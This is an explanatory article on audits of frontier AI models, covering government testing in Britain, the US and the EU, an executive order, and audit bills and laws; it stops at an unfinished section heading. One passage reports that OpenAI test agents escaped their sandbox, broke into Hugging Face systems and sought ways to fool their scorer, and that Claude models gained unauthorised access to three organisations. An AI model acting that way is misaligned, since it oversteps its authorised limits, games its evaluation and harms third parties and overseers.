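# Audits of frontier AI systems by governments and by other AI systems

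## What an audit of an AI system is

In an audit of an AI system, an outsider gathers evidence about the system or the company that built it, judges the evidence against a stated criterion and reports the result. Accountants audit company books this way, and inspectors check aircraft and food plants in a similar way. AI auditing is new, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

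Demand for audits is greatest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance of their day. They are the newest, so people know least about what they can do, and the companies that build them keep most of the details private. Two proposals for examining them have gained support. In one, governments test the models or make the companies submit to auditors. In the other, an AI system carries out some or all of the examination. The two can be combined, since a government office could well use an AI auditor.

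### What there is to examine

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output, most often text into text. It is a large network of simple computing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It runs the model on huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the inner workings of the finished models remain poorly understood. This is the main reason models are hard to audit. An auditor can read the instructions in ordinary software, but a model is mostly numbers, so people learn much of what they know about it by running it and observing what it does.

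During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An auditor has to know which checkpoint they are testing, because the one a government tested in March may differ from the one customers use in May.

A prompt is the input that a person or program gives the model. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty researchers, points out that the chain of thought can reveal abilities and risks that do not show in the final answer.

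An agent is a model that is connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a task in many steps with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a meeting of companies, academics and government institutes, stresses that agents, unlike earlier systems, act directly on whatever they connect to. An agent may delete files before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person uses it.

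A safeguard is any technical measure or procedure for keeping a system from causing harm, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests or a separate filter that blocks them. Companies disable some safeguards during their own tests to see what the model can do without them, so "the model passed" can mean different things depending on which safeguards were active.

### How an audit differs from a test

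The parts of an audit are easiest to see in an example that lacks some of them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI developed a chemistry test with the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale ran the test, which has 600 questions about knowledge that could be used for good or harm, on about 30 frontier models. The models got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67% right. They mostly answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dangerous.

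An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures something about a model. An audit also needs a criterion, such as how much help with chemistry is too much, because without one a score of 67% is neither a pass nor a failure. The auditor needs evidence beyond the score too, including whether the company puts a filter between the model and the public, whether the filter works, and whether the checkpoint tested is the one on sale. Somebody then takes responsibility for judging whether the system meets the criterion, and the audit ends with a report to the people who have to rely on that judgement.

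Red-teaming is one way to get evidence. Testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. If they succeed, they have proved that the system can misbehave in that way, but a week without success proves much less, since the next team may be better or luckier.

Monitoring is the continuous observation of a system. It raises an alarm when something changes or looks wrong, but a person still has to decide what the alarm means. Certification is a formal statement that a system meets a standard, and it is normally based on an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. They want certificates to lapse, or at least be reviewed, once their assumptions no longer hold, and they want continuous monitoring to detect when that happens.

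Their own definition of an audit is stricter than the four-part one. By frontier AI auditing Brundage and colleagues mean that an outside party verifies what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks must rest on deep, secure access to information that is not public. Suppose a university team sends prompts to a public chatbot, compares the answers with a rule against discrimination and publishes its finding. That is an audit in the ordinary sense but not in theirs. Their reason is that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. This is persuasive where a company's safety claims are at stake. As a general rule it would be costly, because most outside assessments today, by their own account, work from public information and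 public products. (Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some interest in where the bar sits.)

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions and how it uses models internally, because a model can do harm even if no customer has ever used it. Six months after they published, an unreleased model at OpenAI caused harm in this way.

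They also grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first level matches the best current practice. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. They estimate that nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels, so even a well-run audit today depends partly on the company's honesty.

### What counts as a breach

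A safety breach is a failure that exposes people to serious harm, such as when a model helps an attacker, lacks a safeguard or acts without authorisation. A clear example is an agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test. An ethical breach violates somebody's rights or an accepted norm. Using a system to turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a nude image without her consent wrongs her even if it damages no computer system. Casper and colleagues list this practice, "nudification", among the kinds of misuse behind a steep rise in incidents.

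Safety breaches and ethical breaches overlap. Brundage and colleagues class biased outputs as unintended system behaviour, along with accidents, and Casper and colleagues treat nudification partly as a matter of child safety. But auditors usually judge the two kinds of breach by different criteria. The criterion for a safety breach tends to be a level of danger, which an engineer can try to measure, while for an ethical breach it is more often a right or a legal duty. People may disagree about what that right or duty requires even when they agree on the facts.

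### Who could do the examining

A government can audit the models with its own staff. The White House took a step in this direction in August 2026, when it completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). A government can also require AI companies to hire outside auditors, much as it requires listed companies to have accountants check their books. Or it can license the auditors, deciding who may do the work and removing those who do it badly.

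Brundage and colleagues do not want to depend entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed, so they would leave the auditing to private firms and non-profits. They would put an "auditor of auditors" above them, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that sets standards for financial auditors, inspects their firms and disciplines them. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards.

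An AI auditor is an AI system that examines another AI system, called the target model. It can send prompts, read the replies, follow up on anything odd and draft a report, and it can repeat this thousands of times. It may work alone, with people seeing only the finished report, or under the direction of people who choose the questions and check the findings.

AI auditors are attractive because there are far more conversations and agent records than people can read. The obvious worry is how to check the auditors themselves. Casper and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that the human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

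Each proposal addresses a different shortage. A government can compel a company to give auditors access, which no AI system can do. An AI auditor can review more material than any team of civil servants, but only if someone has first obtained it.

### How outside audits became a public demand

Governments began founding institutes to test AI models in November 2023, starting with Britain and the United States. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is CAISSI, a division of the Commerce Department that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes' pre-release tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss, although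 it comes from companies that had agreed to the tests. The first audits by AI agents followed in 2025. A break-in brought the subject to the attention of non-specialists.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes, running them as agents in an isolated sandbox with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), starting on 8 July agents exploited a flaw in an internal store of software packages to reach the internet. There they found exposed login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. *Brief independent investigation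 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the program that would score them. They do not seem to have been after money or secrets. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about agents in an earlier run of the same kind of test, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

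The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues was a useful investigation into what OpenAI's agents did and why, but it was not quite an audit. The three investigators were outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of AI. They had more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' work, and they published their findings. But OpenAI had asked for the analysis, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and its narrow scope covered mostly the week from 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not hold the company to any standard, and checking OpenAI's own account of the incident was not part of their task. Such work involves a lot of reading, and they relied on an automatic classifier to sort the messages. The classifier was especially unreliable at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts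 to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories.

Calls for outside scrutiny came within days. On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the White House to investigate together with independent auditors, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. The same day, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Dozens of public interest groups and academics then appealed to Congress. Politicians of both parties also cited the incidents, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, argued for more resources for the government's testing centre. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, pressed for an oversight bill, arguing that AI safety could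 not run "on the honor system". In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Solender and Curi's *Scoop: OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two days after that story appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the frontier companies.

Not all of this was a demand for audits. An investigation of one accident ends when the accident has been explained, whereas audits are repeated and need a standard to measure the company against. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argued that Congress should replace voluntary practice with legally enforceable standards. Without external standards, an auditor can only check whether the company has done what it promised.

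## Governments that test models themselves

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public office that can test frontier models. Britain and the United States ask companies for access. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, has been responsible since June 2026 for deciding which models the government most needs to see. The EU can order a company to answer questions and open its model to testers, and can fine it for refusing.

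### Britain: testing by agreement

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has its own technical staff. No statute lets it demand a model, so a test starts with an agreement between AISI and the company. The company can therefore decide how early AISI gets the model, which checkpoint it gets and which safeguards are off. AISI's staff run the tests and tell the company what they found. Some companies have then fixed the faults, but AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model without fixing them.

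Companies still have reasons to agree. They hear about faults before their customers do, and they can say that a government has examined the model. AISI also publishes some of its findings, which puts a little pressure on companies even without a law. Shortly before a White House meeting with AI companies in August 2026, AISI issued a report warning that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and carried out attacks on their own, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But AISI needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their next models, so it has a reason to soften its public criticism, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so.

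AISI is well funded compared with similar offices. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year for AISI, although Britain has far fewer frontier companies to test.

### The United States: Executive Order 14409

American testing also began by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and did not include all the frontier companies.

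On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route with the security agencies in charge. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays down these steps:

1. Several departments build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are above the threshold. The order's name for these is "covered frontier models".
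2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protect the developer.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

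Every step involving the developer is voluntary. The order also states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe them instead as a review before public release. The threshold determines which models the government reviews, but the order does not set a level of danger at which a model should stay unreleased. The government therefore gets evidence but has no stated criterion to judge it by. The threshold also measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers.

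The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for coverage might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a government collection of sensitive details about frontier models would be a target for attackers.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which sets the detailed terms on which companies hand over their models. On 3 August a White House official said that they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official explained that being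 unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The public therefore knows about the framework only through people who attended the briefings. Some of them told Solender and Curi that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The framework covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national security risk", but it defines neither term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a scheme built on cooperation was never going to work for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is probably right, but the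 framework also excludes American open models, whose developers the government could have asked to cooperate.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were as close to release as possible. This lets the government test something close to what customers will use, but the government learns late about a model that may have been at work inside the company for months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test, so a review just before release could not have prevented the break-in.

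Even the companies know the rules only in part. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, but at the August meeting the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the final document, so attendees have to rely on memory, according to Solender and Curi. Solender and Curi also report that the document contains no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. Companies that the White House did not invite know even less, and Semafor reported a worry in the industry that they may decline to take part because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

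The scheme is voluntary, but two events in June suggest that companies may have little freedom to refuse. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive that forced it to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved some of the access one customer at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this a "soft compliance" system, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. Her description fits June's events better than the wording of the order does. The pressure on Anthropic came from export law, though, not from the testing scheme. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to question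 the basis for it and to ask what standards officials were using to evaluate models.

### CAISSI loses its director and its public voice

Many people in Washington thought the government already had an office for this work. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group CAISI's job, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI was the government's main body for testing models before release and telling the public what they could do, and OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration.

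In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of CAISI, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director since then.

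In June, a week after the president signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. They had also told it to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre went on testing models and advising other agencies, but the public no longer saw the results.

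All this rests on unnamed sources, and the White House did not confirm it. But the Associated Press reported independently in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking why in August. The Journal's sources had described a pause while officials carried out the order. The order's last deadline passed at the start of August, so the pause has outlived its stated reason. (Scale AI did publish the chemistry benchmark that it developed with the centre, but that was a company's publication.)

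Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. The story's source, a White House official, blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that White House officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report to them informally.

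The executive branch can do all this because it created the centre on its own. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. No statute therefore sets its duties, protects its director or requires it to publish. A draft bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times what it gets now.

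### A bill for compulsory review

The American AI Security Act would replace the government's request with a legal duty. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026, and it is now with two committees.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, which would specify the models covered. A developer would have to give the NSA the model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help somebody build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a much wider search than the one in the executive order. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before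 powerful models go public* reports that it could extend the review once, for another 30.

The biggest change is that, according to MeriTalk, the developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This requirement comes close to the licence that the executive order rules out. But if the government failed to finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

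The deadline stops officials from blocking a product by not answering. This matters to critics such as the venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI and warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. But a review can lapse because the reviewers are too busy, and they are likely to be busiest when several companies release powerful models in the same month. The model would then reach the public legally but unexamined. The bill's protection would therefore depend heavily on how many qualified people the NSA could put on each review. It would also depend on what the Commerce Department counted as a substantial modification, because companies often alter their models.

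The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. In November, Gottheimer was already talking about what the next Congress could do.

### The European Union: the power to demand

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American companies. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which could start using its powers over such companies on 2 August 2026, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq.

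Unlike the American order, the Act sets a public standard. Article 53 requires a provider of a general-purpose model to document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm if they fail. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can read these duties in advance, as can anyone checking whether the Commission applies them fairly.

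The procedure for checking a model has four parts:

- **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the company's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. It has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
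- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the company to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has brought to light. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn.
- **Fines (Article 101).** A company that breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading answers, refuses access to its model or fails to take the required measures risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

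The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Some reports put the ceiling at 7%, but that figure comes from a different article, which covers forbidden uses of AI and does not apply to providers of general-purpose models as such. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, whereas 7% would be €1.4 billion.

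People outside the Commission can also start the process. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert can lead to an evaluation, and the Commission may choose panel members to carry it out. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office if they think the provider has broken the rules.

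The AI Office first used these powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of information requests. The first covered safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Office asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with copyright law.

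Within four weeks of getting its powers, the Commission had asked companies about both safety and copyright, whereas the reviews in the American order and bill cover only dangerous abilities. But the Commission's August requests were for documents and did not involve a test, so a company can overstate its safeguards without being caught until somebody tests them.

The Act does not provide for a review before release like the American one. A company can release a model without the Commission's permission, and the public may have been using it for months before the Commission decides to evaluate it. The Act also gives the AI Office the power to inspect premises and interview people, but Mondaq describes this power as applying to AI systems, not to the models inside them. This distinction may not matter much for a company that builds its chatbot on its own model, because the AI Office supervises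 such chatbots directly.

### Arguments for and against testing by the state

One argument for state testing is that governments know things that private testers do not. To judge whether a model makes an attacker more dangerous, a tester needs to know what attackers can already do, and much of that is secret. Gottheimer told an audience in Washington that outside organisations can help developers assess their models, but have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument for government testing of hacking and weapons risks, but it does not apply to discrimination or the misuse of personal data, where the evidence is not classified and the people harmed may know more about it than the NSA does.

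A second argument for government testing is that officials answer to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what these firms see and stop using them. It compares AI with cars, which a federal agency crashes into walls. The agency also shares the results and sets national safety standards. The US government currently tests AI systems, but it does not share the results or set national safety standards for them.

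Governments also have legal power. A company can ignore a critical report by a university or, in Britain, by AISI, but it would risk a fine if it ignored one from the EU. The directive to Anthropic in June showed how quickly the American government can take a model off the market.

That same directive worries people who fear political pressure, because officials who can remove a model without explaining the standard they used can also favour a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one. The treatment of CAISSI's director in April adds to this worry. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the tech industry, though nobody has reported a case of this happening. Others reply that staff who work closer to the president may get more attention and money, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a better-funded office can still be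 ordered to change its report. The Trahan and Obernolte draft would better address the objection, because a centre that exists by statute is harder to silence or reorganise, although a president could still appoint its leaders.

People who otherwise disagree have criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for so important a technology (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the scheme will be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach, called it a "de facto licensing regime" (Fortune, 2026). There are fair reasons to keep the test questions and the threshold secret. Attackers could learn from a published hacking test which skills the government worries about most, and a developer could train a model to score just below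 a published threshold. These reasons do not explain why the public is not allowed to know how long a review takes, who conducts it or what happens if a model does badly.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to notice an error. She would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. They have secure facilities and experience with these agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that the proposal would take some time and money. It would give the government a second opinion without making anything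 secret public, which is probably the most that critics can hope for on the benchmark itself. But the public would still have to trust both the government and the assessors, who would depend on the Defense Department for their contracts.

The last objection is that governments have too few staff. With $10 million a year, CAISSI has to keep up with companies that release new models every few weeks, and agents take far more work to test than chatbots do. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight is not enough, because only the full record of its steps would show a serious mistake along the way. A government can fix the shortage with money, as Britain's spending shows. It can also borrow staff from research centres, as Liu proposes, or appoint outside experts, as the Commission may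 do. This objection is therefore the easiest of the three to answer in principle, but in the United States the answer depends on Congress, which has not yet authorised CAISSI.

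## Laws and agreements that make companies hire an outside auditor

A government that cannot test every model itself can require companies to hire private auditors, whose reports officials then read. As of 4 December 2026, no American law yet required frontier companies to do this. Illinois has passed a law that will require audits starting in 2028, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is still in committee. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December, but the promise is not legally binding. In the EU, companies that sign a voluntary code agree to bring in outside evaluators, and the code is backed by a binding law.

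### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

In most of the American schemes, the auditor checks a company against criteria the company set itself. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. New York and Illinois have very similar rules, according to DLA Piper (2026).

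*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the claims. SB 53 does not make anyone hire an auditor. That is the significant step that Illinois added, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out. (Two newer Californian laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who may work as an auditor.)

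These laws cover only very large harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision. A model that discriminates against thousands of job applicants does not meet this definition, so an auditor who checks a framework has no reason to look for such discrimination.

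### Compliance audits and safety audits

A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while a safety audit checks whether the risk is acceptably low. A company can pass either one and fail the other.

Suppose a company's framework has one rule on hacking. Before each release, staff give the model 200 hacking tasks, and if it completes more than half, the company adds a filter and restricts who may use the model. A new model completes 82 tasks, or 41%. A manager signs the result and the company releases the model without the filter. The compliance auditor finds that staff ran the right tasks on the right checkpoint, counted correctly and got the signature, so the company passes.

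A safety auditor then gives the same model better tools and ten attempts at each task, as a patient attacker would. The model now completes 136 tasks, or 68%, including a simulated attack on the controls of a water plant. The company fails this audit, although nobody broke a rule. The compliance auditor may well have noticed that the original test did not push the model hard enough, but her job was to compare the company's conduct with its framework. The company also chose the threshold, and it would still have passed the compliance audit if it had set the threshold at 90%.

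The opposite can happen too. A company that forgets the signature on a harmless model fails the compliance audit and passes the safety audit.

### The terms side by side

| Instrument | Who hires the outsider | What the outsider checks | How often | Who gets the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (binding, but audits start on 1 January 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Compliance with the Act's safety duties and the company's own framework | Yearly | The company, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
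| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (a bill, not binding) | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Compliance with the company's own framework | Yearly | The company, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the Commerce Department and the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment (a bill, not binding) | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | The Commerce Department and the company, at the same time | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
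| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under a binding Act) | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | The model's systemic risks | As part of a model's risk assessment, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, through the company's report on the model | None in the code, but fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord (not binding) | Six signatories | Whether the company's controls work as intended | No interval given | A committee of the company's board | None |

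### Illinois

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and exceed the revenue threshold.

This is mainly a compliance audit. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. An auditor could therefore criticise a company that formally keeps its promises but gives nobody the authority to stop a release. The framework must address risks from the company's internal use of its models, which is relevant because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test in July.

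The framework must set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company chooses them. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise as little as possible in it.

The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Only the attorney general can sue. A large company may therefore worry more about a published report of a serious deviation than about the fine.

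### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, after splitting up the long draft that would also have written the government's testing centre into law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains both kinds of audit. Large developers would get a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department, whose assessment comes close to a safety audit. It would work like this:

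1. The verifier sends its findings and recommended corrections to the department and the company simultaneously, so the company cannot sit on them.
2. Within 14 days the company tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the department a summary that includes the opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

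If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

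The bill's criterion for acceptable precautions is difficult to apply. Precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster and weigh it against future benefits. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and the criterion could allow a good deal of danger if the model is very useful.

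Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but finds two gaps in its coverage. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research venture could spend well over $10 billion and escape the assessment because it has no revenue. (It would escape the compliance audit for the same reason.) The department could raise the threshold for computing power but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation. An amendment could easily close both gaps.

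The bill has supporters among companies and their critics. OpenAI backed parts of it in September, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written", but he called this one "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", King reports.

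The bill is unlikely to pass this year. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The present bill lapses with this Congress, but Democrats will control both chambers of the next one.

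The original version would stop states from imposing their own new obligations on frontier audits, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of that version's targets. Congress could therefore displace the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

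### The EU's Code of Practice

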